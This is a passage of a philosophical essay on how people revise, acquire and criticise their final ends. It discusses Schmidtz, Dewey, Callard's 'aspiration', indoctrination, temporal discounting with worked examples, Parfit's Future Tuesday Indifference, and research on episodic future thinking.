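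Kate may have no decisive reason to prefer surgery to her other options, such as becoming an astronaut or a jazz guitarist. Schmidtz thinks she can still choose rationally, because at some point picking something is clearly better than waiting. The same is true of choosing means. A man who needs a car and finds several equally good ones would be foolish to keep walking until one proved best.

The process could start with prestige. Kate might choose surgery at eighteen because people admire it, become absorbed in the work, and hardly think about admiration at forty. Schmidtz compares such starting points to launching pads, which are meant to be left behind. Yet the process gives Kate no reason to stop wanting prestige. She has gained a second final end, whether or not the first has faded.

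Schmidtz would criticise an end Kate already has by asking how much it gives her to live for. Drug use does badly on this measure because it weakens the user's capacity to pursue or care about anything. Prestige might do badly too if chasing it left her unable to take an interest in work that nobody would notice.

An instrumentalist can accept nearly all of this. Every choice Schmidtz describes serves an end the chooser already has, and he says he has shown that final ends are rational as choices, not that they are rational in themselves. If someone offered Kate a fortune to take a pill that would make her love collecting bottle tops, she might have an excellent reason to acquire that end, but bottle tops would be no more worth collecting than before.

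Schmidtz also tries to show that no end has to remain unjustified at the top of the chain. Survival begins as a brute instinct. Finding things to live for strengthens a person's will to survive and gives her a reason to go on living. The chain becomes a circle in which each end has a rationale. This may be better than a chain that just stops, but a devoted cult member could complete the circle as easily as Kate.

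### What the pursuit costs and brings

The American pragmatist John Dewey thought it irrational to settle on an end before considering what the means to it would involve and what else would follow from achieving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates his view with a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log that would span it is narrow at one end, her balance is bad, and a hungry-looking bear is on the other side. As she works out what getting to the lake would involve, the lake becomes less attractive. Until then, she had only an incomplete idea of what she was aiming at.

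Dewey (1922), in *Human Nature and Conduct*, goes further and describes an end as itself a means, which people set up to direct what they are doing now. In his example, people first shot, liked some of the results, and then made targets so that shooting would be more interesting. In his view, people who treat an end as fixed stop looking at its other consequences, and he lists professional achievement among the aims they use to quiet their doubts. Kate might tell herself that she has always wanted a post at a famous hospital, and never notice that she would spend less time operating and more time flattering donors. If she noticed, she might come to care less about the post and, after a few such discoveries, less about prestige.

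One difficulty is that the drawbacks of pursuing an end matter only to someone who cares about something else. The walker turns back because she is afraid of getting hurt, and Kate hesitates because she likes to operate. Dewey admits, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that judgement eventually reaches "the brute act of holding something dear". He answers that judgement needn't always stop at the same place. Kate may appraise next year what she takes for granted today, so no end is permanently exempt from appraisal, even though she can't appraise all of them at once.

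Even so, in much of this reasoning, an end is outweighed but not revised. If somebody built a bridge and removed the bear, the walker would probably want to see the lake as much as ever. We can test Kate's case the same way, by asking whether she would still be delighted if prestige came to her without any sacrifice.

Dewey thought that appraisal changes what people like as well as what they choose. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a man who usually cares more about a suit's price and durability than its style needs one for job interviews. He decides that style matters more this time, and comes to prize it more than he did before. An instrumentalist will grant that his tastes have changed, but argue that he had a reason only to buy a stylish suit, as a means to getting the job, and that his new taste could be a side effect. People also tend to stop wanting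 what they can't have, and the fox in the fable did so without learning anything about the grapes.

### Learning from experience what matters

Suppose Kate eventually wins a major award and feels flat. She blames tiredness, but she feels the same after the next honour. Meanwhile, a long, difficult operation that few people will hear about leaves her happy for days. She concludes that prestige matters less than she thought and doing difficult work well matters more.

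People generalise from disappointments and pleasant surprises to what is worth wanting, much as they generalise from observations to what the world is like. Elijah Millgram calls this practical induction. In *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, he discusses attending to pleasure as a way to find out which things are desirable in themselves. He also argues that someone can learn what the objects of her desires are really like, find that they are incompatible, and so be rationally required to revise her desires. He thinks instrumentalism is dominant mainly because there seem to be no clear alternatives.

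Here Kate does seem to revise a final end. She hasn't found that prestige requires too much sacrifice, or that it fails to bring her something else she wanted. An instrumentalist might say that she wanted pleasure all along and has discovered that prestige is a poor means to it. But people can want things they will never experience. Fehige's example is wanting flowers to grow on one's grave. The thought is pleasant, but the person wants the flowers, not a pleasant experience. Schmidtz adds that people become happy by achieving things they care about for their own sake, since otherwise the achievement would give them nothing to be happy about.

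Fehige's account of ends suggests a better reply. If an accurate picture of prestige would never have pleased Kate, then it was never dear to her, and the award corrected a false belief about her ends. This reply can explain many disappointments, but Kate pursued prestige for twenty years, gave up her weekends for it and didn't want it as a means to anything else. If a final end is something a person pursues for its own sake, she had one and has revised it for a reason. The instrumentalist can deny this only by reserving the word "end" for what would please her if she saw it clearly, and then much of what people call changing their ends is really discovering them. The reply also doesn't fit a surgeon who saw her early honours accurately and enjoyed them, but later grew tired of them. However, she may just have changed without learning anything.

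Millgram has to explain why pleasure and disappointment are evidence of what matters. Schmidtz describes a chess grandmaster who finds chess supremely important partly because he is losing the capacity to find anything else important. His experience would keep seeming to confirm that he was right about chess. Similarly, if Kate had spent those twenty years among flatterers, she might enjoy each award more than the last and conclude that she had been right about prestige from the start. Induction about the weather can go wrong too, but the weather doesn't depend on the forecaster's hopes, whereas what Kate can enjoy depends partly on what she has been pursuing.

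## How can someone learn to value what she does not yet value?

Kate learned what mattered from things she happened to enjoy, but some people work at enjoying something they don't yet enjoy. *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018), describes a woman who wants to appreciate classical music and has to pinch herself to stay awake at the symphony. Her reason is hard to say, because if she already valued music for its own sake, she wouldn't need to pinch herself, and if she doesn't value it, it isn't clear why she bothers.

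### The dilemma of self-creation

The difficulty comes from Strawson's (1994) argument, in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, that nobody is ultimately responsible for her own character. To choose what kind of person to be, someone needs principles of choice, such as preferences or ideals. To be responsible for that choice, she must be responsible for those principles, so she must have chosen them using earlier principles, and so on without end. In practice the series starts with heredity and upbringing, which nobody chooses. Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but denies that this makes them ultimately responsible for the result.

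Callard adapts this into a dilemma about values. Suppose a woman comes to value something new. If the new value follows from her old ones, she has only worked out what she was already committed to, and nothing fundamental has changed. If it doesn't, it came to her by accident or through outside influence, so she didn't bring about the change herself.

Even a more dramatic change faces the same dilemma. Suppose someone values her health and hates exercise, then learns that she can't be healthy without exercise and comes to value it. She could have given up on health instead. Either she kept it because it mattered more to her, in which case her old values determined the choice, or nothing determined the choice and she was lucky. Callard finds the same problem in Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man torn between his mother and the Resistance. Whichever he chooses, he already cared about it,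 and we still have to explain how he came to care.

### Hospitality and classics

Callard starts by contrasting two changes in her own life. In one, she gave up vegetarianism out of hospitality. She could see in advance what she would gain, because she already cared about being a good guest. She calls this kind of change self-cultivation.

Becoming a classicist was different, because she was trying to come to like classics, not just sampling it as one might sample a new flavour of ice cream. When she started a doctorate in the subject in her early twenties, she would probably have said that she wanted "a fulfilling life", and couldn't have said much more. She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. After a while she did come to like classics. She felt grateful to the scribes who had copied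 the manuscripts, and responsible for keeping the texts alive for others. Her earlier values hadn't required any of this, and she was ready to let classics change many of them. She calls this process aspiration.

A sceptic will say that she must have had some appreciation of classics from the start, and that this appreciation explains her progress just as hospitality explains the meat. Callard agrees that she had some, but thinks it was too faint to explain her progress. A general wish to do something with her life, one of Schmidtz's maieutic ends, also couldn't explain why she settled on classics in particular, unless she was gradually coming to see what was good about it.

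### How the later self sets the standard

In self-cultivation, the earlier self decides what the later self should be like. This often makes sense, as when a smoker resolves to quit. He is thinking more clearly than he will during a craving, so his later self has reason to keep the resolution. But a beginner in music is a worse judge of music than the person she hopes to become. Callard therefore gives authority to the later self, who appreciates music and sets the standard that the beginner tries to meet.

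This is how she escapes the dilemma. The two selves are rationally connected, so the change isn't an accident. Yet the later self's love of music is new, because it doesn't derive from anything the beginner valued. The value of music justifies the years of effort, whereas in self-cultivation the values a person starts with justify the effort.

Callard's reversal concerns justification, so it doesn't require the future to cause the past. The beginner's desires cause her later appreciation, and that appreciation determines whether the desires were justified. Similarly, a finished proof shows which rough drafts were making progress, although it didn't cause them.

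Callard calls the beginner's reasons "proleptic", or anticipatory. *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (Katsafanas, 2019) describes her main example, which compares two students in a music appreciation class. One wants a good grade and doesn't mind how he gets it. The other wants one too, and may promise herself chocolate for listening a bit longer, but she would refuse a shortcut that brought her no closer to appreciating music. She would be exaggerating her love of music if she said she was listening because it is valuable in itself, but if she mentioned only the grade, she would sound like the first student. Callard thinks she has a single reason with two "faces", one that appeals to the person she is now and one that belongs to the person she is trying to be. If she had two separate reasons instead, she would already be a music lover, and it would be odd for her to enroll in a music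 appreciation class.

The student is also uncertain in a different way from someone with a vague goal. A man who wants an entertaining evening, but hasn't decided what kind, still knows why he should finish his work in the afternoon. The student doesn't fully know why she is taking the class, so she doesn't fully know why she is buying a bus pass to get there.

### Do aspirants need a special kind of reason?

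John Schwenkler, reviewing the book in The Philosophers' Magazine, finds the case for proleptic reasons powerful. The student listens in order to produce the desire that is supposed to motivate her listening, whereas on the usual view a rational action aims to fulfil a desire the agent already has.

Katsafanas agrees that people try to acquire new values but sees no special puzzle in it. He gives the example of running, which he used to hate. He liked some things that came with it, such as being outside, clearing his mind and facing a challenge, so he tried to make himself enjoy the running too. As he got fitter, running stopped being unpleasant, which removed a reason against it. He also discovered pleasures he hadn't noticed before, such as a sense of control over his own fatigue. Eventually he loved running for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, though the reasons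 changed.

Callard could reply that this was self-cultivation, since he took up running for the sake of things he already valued. But then self-cultivation can produce a new final value, which counts against the first half of her dilemma. His decision to run followed from his old values, but his love of running didn't, because it depended on what he found out by running.

Katsafanas also objects to the argument for a reason with two faces. A skilled athlete wants opponents who might beat him, and he wants to win. He could make the game harder by stuffing rocks in his socks, or win easily by playing against children, but neither would satisfy both wants. Together, they give him a reason to look for strong but beatable opponents, and nobody thinks this requires a new theory of reasons. The student is also not unusual in being inarticulate about her reasons. Someone quarrelling with a friend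 may have no idea which old resentments are driving him, yet he is quarrelling intentionally. The student can at least say that music seems valuable to her, that people she respects love it, and that she would like to understand why.

Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, thinks Callard has misdescribed the student. A more believable student has heard a piece that absorbed her, or one that baffled and intrigued her, and she wants more of whatever that was. When the homework bores her, she reminds herself why she signed up. "Music interests me, and I'm still new to it" is a good reason for a learner to have, not a defective copy of an expert's reason. Her choice is no more mysterious than that of a man who orders liver and onions for the first time without knowing what he will like about it.

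The student in Callard's example seems to get little or no pleasure from music. Wolfson suggests that the student is really moved by guilt or vanity, because she thinks a person like her ought to appreciate it. That is also a motive she already has. Callard concedes that aspirants are more self-oriented than they should be. Someone trying to become kind may respond to having hurt a friend by worrying about her own progress. Wolfson doubts that this is typical, and points out that people newly in love don't have to fight off boredom.

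Wolfson seems right about what motivates people to start learning to value something and to continue. A person already has a partial grasp of the value, and if that is enough to interest her, it is enough to explain what she does. This is a weaker objection to Callard's claim about justification. The student's interest explains why she goes to class, but it would explain this equally well if music were not worth the effort. Whether her effort is worthwhile depends on the music she is trying to learn to appreciate. The same is true of a prospector drilling for oil, but the prospector knows from the start what would count as success, while the student's idea of success changes as she learns.

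Strawson could accept all of this. Callard acknowledges, in a passage Wolfson quotes, that aspiration begins before the aspirant has any control over it. If the student's interest began at a concert her aunt took her to, she isn't responsible for that, and Strawson can still deny that she is ultimately responsible for the person she became. Callard has shown at most that much of what happened afterwards was the student's own work. Klemick defends a similarly modest view in *Two Sorts of Self-Creation*. He asks readers to think of a few things they care about and count how many became important to them without their own actions contributing, and his own count is zero. Since the values that actions depend on also depend on earlier actions, he sees no reason to give the values all the credit.

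### Aspiration and indoctrination

Suppose a young man meets some unusually calm people at a retreat and joins their group, which venerates its founder. He doesn't share their devotion, and takes this as a sign that he is missing something. He goes to daily classes, rewards himself for sitting through the founder's lectures, and relies on senior members to judge his progress. After three years his devotion is real, and he sees his early efforts as steps towards it. So far, his story is the same as the music student's.

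Callard can distinguish the two cases only by looking at what each person ends up valuing. She assumes that the changes she discusses are for the better, and she holds that her distinction between self-cultivation and aspiration applies only to such changes. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, discusses a similar claim in the book, that nobody can aspire to be a gangster. On Callard's view, aspiration has to be towards something good, and there is nothing good in being a gangster, so a would-be gangster is merely ambitious. By the same reasoning, if the founder doesn't deserve devotion, the recruit was never an aspirant.

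This is consistent, but it doesn't help someone who is still learning to value something. The student and the recruit only partly understand what they are pursuing, so neither can easily check that it is worth having. Thomason points out that they may not even know whether they are making progress. A woman trying to like yoga can find it hard to tell whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so, especially if her friends expect her to be the sort of person who likes it.

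It can also be hard to tell which aims are good enough to count. Thomason's example is the band Motörhead, whose singer wanted it to be the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world. The band could turn up its amplifiers and practise playing faster to achieve this, and success may be good in some way, though not morally. We would need an independent standard to settle such cases, and Callard's account of how people acquire values assumes there is one.

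Even a good value can be the product of indoctrination. Beddor (2023) discusses a re-education camp that instils belief in evolutionary theory, and remarks that a centre for musical appreciation would serve equally well as an example. He suggests that indoctrinated people typically hold the resulting beliefs uncritically or dogmatically, whatever their content. Someone who left the centre loving Mozart but unable to consider any criticism of him would have acquired a good value in a bad way. Callard can object that this person didn't do the work himself, but that objection may not apply to a willing inmate who worked very hard.

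Her description of aspiration sometimes sounds close to dogmatism. She writes, in a passage Halpern quotes in *What the Straus Center Is Reading*, that aspirants aim to become "immune or insensitive" to opposing values. This can be harmless. A wife who is trying to stop hating her husband hopes that spite will no longer influence her, but she can still listen to a friend who thinks he treats her badly. The recruit can't listen in the same way if he has learned to regard every doubt as a moral failing.

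Philosophers of education have not agreed on a test for indoctrination, despite hundreds of publications on it (Lang 2009, *The DDI, ESK, and ME*). Garnett (2015), in *Freedom and indoctrination*, explains what is wrong with ordinary indoctrination in terms of "social autonomy", a kind of freedom that concerns a person's independence from the wills of others. Both this idea and Beddor's are more practical than asking whether the value is a good one, because a student can apply them before she has finished learning. She can notice whether her teachers let her disagree and whether she could leave.

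### Is it reasonable to trust a teacher?

A patient knows that she wants a cure, and she can leave the medical knowledge to her doctor. The music student is trying to appreciate music herself, which her teacher can't do for her. She relies on the teacher to tell her whether she is getting it right, and should need this less as she improves. Callard compares her to a child learning to ride a bike while someone holds on.

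Callard thinks college teachers should neither act like parents, who know what is good for a child, nor treat students as customers who already know what they want. Her best teacher would stare at her while she spoke and then often say only "Another sentence." To her surprise, Callard always had one. She also thinks it matters that a university offers many subjects and that its professors guide students only in directions the students have chosen. Callard herself started in physics before coming to classics. A university student can compare enthusiasts for different subjects, while the recruit may meet only people who venerate the founder.

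Wolfson doubts that aspirants depend on others more than anyone else does. A social climber who studies wine only to impress people also needs correction, whereas the blues singer Paul Pena taught himself Tuvan throat singing after coming across the music. Katsafanas notes that Callard's aspirants all have models to learn from, and that she never considers someone who tries to appreciate something nobody else values. Such a person would have no one to correct her mistakes or to indoctrinate her.

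Crockett's *The Role of Positive and Negative Moral Comparisons in Aspirational Projects* argues that, for those who have role models, comparing themselves with people they admire can help make the project rational. Whether it does seems to depend on what other evidence the learner has. Suppose a music student's teacher tells her that a melody from the opening returns in an altered form, and the next time she listens she hears it and is delighted. She now has some evidence that he knows something worth learning. Her delight matters because noticing something new would not be enough, since a student of astrology also learns to see things in a chart that she used to miss. The enthusiasm of other music lovers is weaker evidence than it looks, because most people who tried and failed to love music have stopped coming to concerts, so she should talk to a few of those people as well.

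Trusting a teacher is also safer when quitting has only minor consequences. Wolfson observes that dropping a music class may look bad on a transcript, but someone who discovers that parenthood isn't for her is still a parent.

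## Is it a mistake to care only about the near or the superficial?

A student who drops a music class because tonight's homework is boring may be giving up something she would have enjoyed for decades. She may have good reasons, since she might never come to like music. But if tonight matters more to her only because it is tonight, her goal is myopic. She may be making a mistake, or she may simply have different priorities from her more patient classmates.

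### Discounting and changes of mind

Discounting the future means giving a benefit less weight the longer one has to wait for it. This is often sensible, because the benefit may never arrive or the person may die before receiving it. Philosophers mostly argue about preferring a benefit merely because it comes sooner, even after allowing for these risks.

In exponential discounting, each day of delay removes the same proportion of a reward's value. If *A* is the amount, *D* the delay in days and δ the fraction of the value that survives each day, the present value is *V* = *A*δ^*D*. People's choices often fit a hyperbolic curve better:

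*V* = *A*/(1 + *kD*)

Here *k* sets how steeply the person discounts. The first few days of waiting reduce the value a lot, and later days reduce it much less.

Suppose two people can each have 50 on day 10 or 100 on day 12. One is a hyperbolic discounter with *k* = 1 per day, a rate far steeper than most people apply to money but one that keeps the arithmetic simple. The other is an exponential discounter for whom a reward halves in value with each day of delay.

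| | 50 on day 10 | 100 on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, seen from day 0 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Hyperbolic, seen from day 9 | 25 | 25 |
| Hyperbolic, seen from day 10 | 50 | 33 |
| Exponential, seen from day 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Exponential, seen from day 10 | 50 | 25 |

The hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for the 100, is undecided on day 9 and takes the 50 on day 10, although she has learned nothing new about either reward. From ten days away, the extra two-day wait takes only 15% off a reward's value, but on day 10 it takes off 67%. If she foresees this on day 0, she would pay up to 3.1 to have the 50 locked away. On day 10 she would pay up to 16.7 to get it back.

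She therefore has her own reasons to change. Her values on day 0 favour being more patient on day 10, so the change would be an improvement by her old standard. But if offered 50 today or 100 in two days, she still wants the 50 today. Like Augustine, who remembered praying for chastity, "but not yet", she wants to become patient later, and tomorrow she will have the same reason to put it off. She will accept a change that starts now only if it improves her later choices enough to make up for what she loses today.

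The exponential discounter never changes his mind about the two rewards. He is extremely short-sighted, since at his discount rate an hour of agony a month away counts for about a billionth as much as an hour of agony now. Yet he carries out every plan he makes, and he would give up nothing to bind himself. When the agony comes he may well wish he had acted differently, but he foresaw this and didn't care enough to prevent it. To criticise him, we need a reason why he should care now about what will matter to him later.

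### Does the future have a claim on the present?

Henry Sidgwick held in *The Methods of Ethics* that a difference in time alone is no reason to care more about one moment of one's life than another. This view, called temporal neutrality, allows someone to prefer a nearer good because it is more certain, but not because it is nearer. Sidgwick thought that a person's good on the whole is made up of what happens to her at different times, and that every moment is equally a part of it.

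In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued against the view that only present desires give reasons. Suppose a man now wants to eat a persimmon tomorrow, but knows that by then he won't want it. On that view, he has a reason to buy a persimmon that he will have no reason to eat. He also has no reason to prepare for a desire he knows he will have, unless he already cares about it. Nagel thought that anyone who reasons this way fails to see himself as one person who persists through time.

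Adrian Piper makes a related point against the philosopher Richard Brandt in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. A woman wants now to go to bed at nine, and knows that at nine she will want to watch *Star Trek*. Brandt thought that her present desire moves her in a way that the foreseen one can't. Piper replies that Brandt confused wanting something now with wanting it to happen now. Both events would happen at nine, and the woman may know that the later desire will be stronger. Piper thinks this knowledge can be enough to make her plan for the later desire. This seems right about many people, but it shows only that foresight *can* move someone without the help of a present desire, and the exponential discounter has the foresight without being moved by it.

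He also has a reply to Sidgwick, which Derek Parfit developed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), although Parfit himself criticized myopia. An egoist asks why she should give up her own good for someone else's. On the present-aim theory, which makes a person's reasons depend on what she cares about now, someone can equally ask why she should give up what she cares about now for what she will care about later. Sidgwick had noticed the parallel. If it can matter *whose* pain it is, it is hard to see why it can't matter *when* it is, so an egoist who insists on temporal neutrality has to explain why she is neutral between times but not between people.

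The dispute continues among philosophers who agree that all reasons come from desires. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer (2020) imagines a young mountaineer who jumps from rock to rock along a cliff without a rope. He knows a fall could disable him and that he would then curse his younger self, but he says he couldn't care less. "Currentists" think only present desires are an ultimate source of reasons, so on their view he has no reason to be careful if he means it. David Sobel disagrees. He proposes that if someone will later have a reason to get something, she now has a reason to help bring it about. He compares this to the principle of taking the means to one's ends, which also applies to people whether or not they care about it.

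Shemmer finds Sobel's argument circular. Sobel says that a person who follows the principle serves her own concerns, but the dispute is about whether her future concerns are among the ones she should serve now. The fact that the mountaineer will still be the same person in ten years doesn't help the argument either. His birthday in ten years will also be his own, but he has no reason to celebrate it today. The principle also seems too demanding. If a scholar learned that he would one day lose all his intellectual interests and live for money, he would have to start working towards wealth now, although he sees nothing attractive in such a life.

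The scholar's case is a weaker objection when applied to pain. He and his later self disagree about what is worth having, whereas the mountaineer and his later self both hate being in pain. They differ only in whether they are asked to care about it beforehand or while it is happening. So a narrower principle about future suffering might hold even if Sobel's general one doesn't, though a currentist will want to know what supports it.

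Shemmer thinks future reasons have authority now only in some cases. People are often wrong about what they care about, so it can make sense for them to adopt a policy of giving their future a stable weight, whatever they feel on a given day. The mountaineer who says he couldn't care less may well be mistaken about himself. That possibility would give many reckless people grounds for caution, but not someone who is right about what he cares about.

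Temporal neutrality also has an awkward consequence. Suppose a patient wakes up in hospital and can't remember whether she had a long, painful operation yesterday or is due to have a short one tomorrow. Parfit pointed out that most of us would hope for the long one, because it would be over. A strictly neutral person would hope for the short one. This doesn't vindicate exponential discounting, because preferring pain to be in the past is different from preferring it to be in the distant future, and nobody can act to move pain into the past. But either most of us are mistaken about the operations, or a mere difference in time can sometimes matter.

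### Future Tuesday Indifference

Myopia is so common that our reactions to it may be a poor guide to whether it is a mistake. Parfit invented a stranger case, a hedonist who cares equally about all his future pleasures and pains, except that he doesn't care at all about those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. He has no odd beliefs about Tuesdays, and he knows that when the day comes he will mind the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this plainly irrational, because a pain's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about it. If Parfit is right, someone can be mistaken in what he cares about without making any error of fact or logic.

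Sharon Street defended a more coherent version of the hedonist in 2009. She calls such people ideally coherent eccentrics, because their strange values are fully consistent and rest on no false beliefs. She argues that a coherent eccentric makes no mistake, as part of a wider theory that all value depends on valuers. On her account, we think he is mistaken because we picture an ordinary man with a quirk that would frustrate his many other concerns. Someone with no such concerns would be so unlike us that it is hard to be confident about what he should want.

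It isn't clear that Parfit's man is coherent in this way. Richard Chappell, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), discusses Street's observation that the man's selves at different times would be in conflict. On Monday he books the operation for Tuesday, and at midnight he regrets it. If he foresees this, he has grounds for binding himself, as the hyperbolic discounter does, except that he would be making sure that he suffers. A conflict between earlier and later preferences shows that one of them has to give way, but it doesn't show which. We could remove the conflict by supposing that the man doesn't mind pain even while it is Tuesday, but then it is hard to see in what sense he would be in agony.

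Parfit objects that the man's line is arbitrary. We might support this objection by comparing ends with theories. A physicist would reject a law of gravity that made an exception for Tuesdays, and perhaps we should reject ends with arbitrary exceptions too. However, the exponential discounter passes this test fairly well. His outlook needs only one more number than temporal neutrality, and it applies the same rule to every day. An eccentric can also ask why simplicity should matter for ends, since ends, unlike theories, don't describe anything.

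People who share Parfit's reaction to the Tuesday case have some evidence that a coherent preference can be a mistake. The claim that nearness is as irrelevant as the day of the week goes further, and an exponential discounter can reject it while agreeing that the hedonist is absurd.

### Making the future vivid

Whether or not myopia is a mistake, people do try to overcome it. Becker and Mulligan (1997), in *The Endogenous Determination of Time Preference*, modelled a consumer who makes an effort to discount her future less. She might visit elderly relatives, for instance, so that her own old age seems more real to her. In a simplified version, she chooses an amount of effort *S* to maximise

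*u*(now) − *c*(*S*) + β(*S*) × *u*(later)

where *c* is the cost of the effort and β is the weight she gives to later satisfaction, which rises as she makes more effort. Suppose her later satisfaction is worth 100 and she weights it at 0.5, so that it contributes 50 to the total. If a weekend of reflection costs 5 and raises the weight to 0.6, the future now contributes 60, and she comes out 5 ahead. The effort pays best for people who have a lot to look forward to, which helps explain how wealth and the risk of an early death can affect people's patience.

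The woman comes out ahead only because the model scores her new outlook by its own weight. By her old weight, the future still contributes 50, and she has lost 5 on the weekend. Comparing the two totals assumes that an old and a new self can be put on a common scale, which is as hard to justify here as it was for the research life and the family life. The model also implies, oddly, that a woman with bleak prospects she couldn't change would accept some loss to think less about her future. If later satisfaction is worth −100, raising the weight turns −50 into −60.

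The effort is easier to justify if she gave the future little weight because she had never really pictured it. In that case the weekend corrects a failure of imagination, and Bernard Williams counted imagination as part of sound deliberation. Psychologists have run many experiments on this, using a technique called episodic future thinking. A participant imagines a specific event in her own future, such as a holiday in two months, in as much detail as she can, then chooses between, say, €5 now and €10 in two months. A control group does something else before choosing, such as recalling what they did yesterday.

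Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit (2022), in *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking*, combined 174 effect sizes from 48 articles, with 3,882 participants. Imagining the future made choices more patient by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. Correcting for missing unpublished results lowered this to 0.30. The unpublished studies they found averaged 0.31, which was not statistically significant on its own. The effect was larger when people imagined events involving the delayed reward itself (0.71) than any future event they liked (0.39). It was also larger in people prone to impulsive choices, such as smokers and people with obesity. Colton, Connors and colleagues (2024), in *Episodic future thinking improves intertemporal choice and food choice*, later combined 12 studies of 951 adults with overweight or obesity and found an effect of 0.55 on discounting of delayed rewards.

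Rösch and colleagues report two findings that make it doubtful that the technique simply corrects a failure of imagination. First, people with amnesia have great difficulty imagining future events but don't discount more steeply than other people. Second, imagining pleasant events had an effect of 0.52, neutral ones only 0.18, and unpleasant ones none that the researchers could detect, although few studies had tried them. Someone who imagined her future accurately would presumably picture illnesses as well as holidays. Rösch and colleagues add that people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long a reward will please them, so some participants may be waiting for a reward because they expect to enjoy it more than they will.

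The effect often doesn't last once people stop imagining the future. In *Episodic Future Thinking as an Intervention for Alcohol Use Disorder*, Fontes, Tomlinson and colleagues (2026) assigned 64 heavy drinkers to imagine either future events or, as a control, recent ones, and texted them reminders of these events twice a day for four weeks. Those who imagined future events discounted less in the two sessions in which descriptions of their events appeared on the screen as they chose. Without the descriptions, at the end of the four weeks and a month later, they discounted no less than the control group. They reported drinking less over the weeks, but the two groups never differed significantly in how much they drank.

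More practice may help, though the evidence is thin. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of episodic future thinking in patients with chronic diseases*, reviewed 20 studies, half of which tested only a single session. In one small trial, a week of daily practice had no effect on discounting. In the longest trial, 64 adults with prediabetes followed a six-month weight-loss programme. Those who also practised imagining their future discounted less than the others, even without a reminder, but they didn't lose more weight, exercise more or have better blood sugar. Training does seem to make people better at imagining their future, and Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Intervention on Episodic Future Thinking*, pooled studies of it and found that the improvement could last until follow-up. But a person can get better at picturing her old age without caring about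 it more.

Some studies have found no effect. *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* (2025) reports no significant change in how people weighed nearer against later years of life, and *Evaluating Future Thinking Priming Effects on Delay Discounting Among Young Adult Drinkers* reports none for money. Together, the trials look more like evidence that people choose differently while thinking about the future than that they have come to value it differently. Such a nudge can still be useful, because the hyperbolic discounter needs help only on day 10, and a text message that morning might be enough.

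Other people who look myopic may not have myopic goals. In *Future Orientedness*, Knowles and Postlewaite (2023) used answers that Americans gave in the 1970s about planning ahead to predict how fast their households' wealth would grow many years later. The answers also helped predict choices such as whether to smoke. Knowles and Postlewaite think the differences between people have more to do with how effectively they plan than with how much they discount the future. If so, many people with no savings care about their old age as much as anyone, and they need a better way to plan rather than new values.

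### Goals held without reflection

Kate, the surgeon who wanted prestige for its own sake and had never weighed it against anything else, was patient enough to give up twenty years of weekends for it. Her goal was shallow rather than myopic, and it is less obvious that a shallow goal conflicts with anything she cares about.

Harry Frankfurt suggested in 1971 that such a conflict might lie between people's desires and their desires about those desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. Frankfurt contrasted two drug addicts, both of whom have some desire to stop. One hates his addiction and struggles against it, so taking the drug is a defeat for him. The other doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt called him a "wanton", and thought that a creature who never cares which of its desires it acts on isn't fully a person.

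Suppose a friend asks Kate whether she is glad that she cares so much about being admired. If the question makes her wince, she has found a fault in her goal by her own values, without having to learn that prestige fails to please her. But she may think it over and decide that she *is* glad. Her goal is then the same but no longer shallow, because she now has a view of its worth.

Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that a desire about a desire is only another desire, so it isn't clear why it should take priority over other desires. Kate may wince at her ambition only because her mother thought ambition was vulgar, and on reflection she may decide that her ambition is worthwhile and her mother was wrong. Watson gave priority to a person's judgement of what is worth wanting, which need not match the strength of any of her desires.

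Charles Taylor gave this kind of judgement a central place in *What Is Human Agency?* (1977). Someone who can't both have lunch and go for a swim has to decide which she wants more, which Taylor calls weak evaluation. In strong evaluation, a person judges the desires themselves as generous or petty, brave or cowardly. A man who keeps a spiteful remark to himself because it would be petty is rejecting the desire to say it, rather than giving it up for something he wants more, and he would stay quiet even if speaking had no bad consequences for him. In Taylor's view, someone who only ever weighs one desire against another lacks depth, because her only reason for calling one kind of life better than another is that she prefers it.

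If Kate only weighs her desires, she can find fault with her love of prestige only when it gets in the way of something else, such as time in the operating theatre. Strong evaluation would let her criticise it as vain even when it gets in the way of nothing. But people mostly take ideas like vanity from those around them, so someone can evaluate strongly, and with great depth, in terms that don't deserve her trust. Owen Wingrave's family would have called his refusal to become a soldier cowardly, and a recruit to a cult learns a rich vocabulary for condemning doubt as impure.

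A life with little of this kind of reflection need not be defective, as Owen Flanagan argued against Taylor. Imagine a man who keeps goats, loves his wife and plays cards on Sundays, and has never asked himself whether these things are worthier than any others. On the account of valuing that Callard takes from Scheffler, he can value his wife fully without ever having compared her with anything. Conversely, a collector might decide after years of reflection that bottle tops matter more than anything else, and most people would still call his goal superficial. Whether someone has examined a goal is a separate question from whether the goal is worth having.

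Reflection doesn't have to end in a ranking either. In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett defend ambivalence against the popular ideal of inner harmony. They understand ambivalence as inconsistent desire that a person leaves unresolved. A daughter may want her dying father to be out of pain and also want him to stay alive. If she understands both desires and can't put either first, it seems wrong to say she hasn't thought hard enough.

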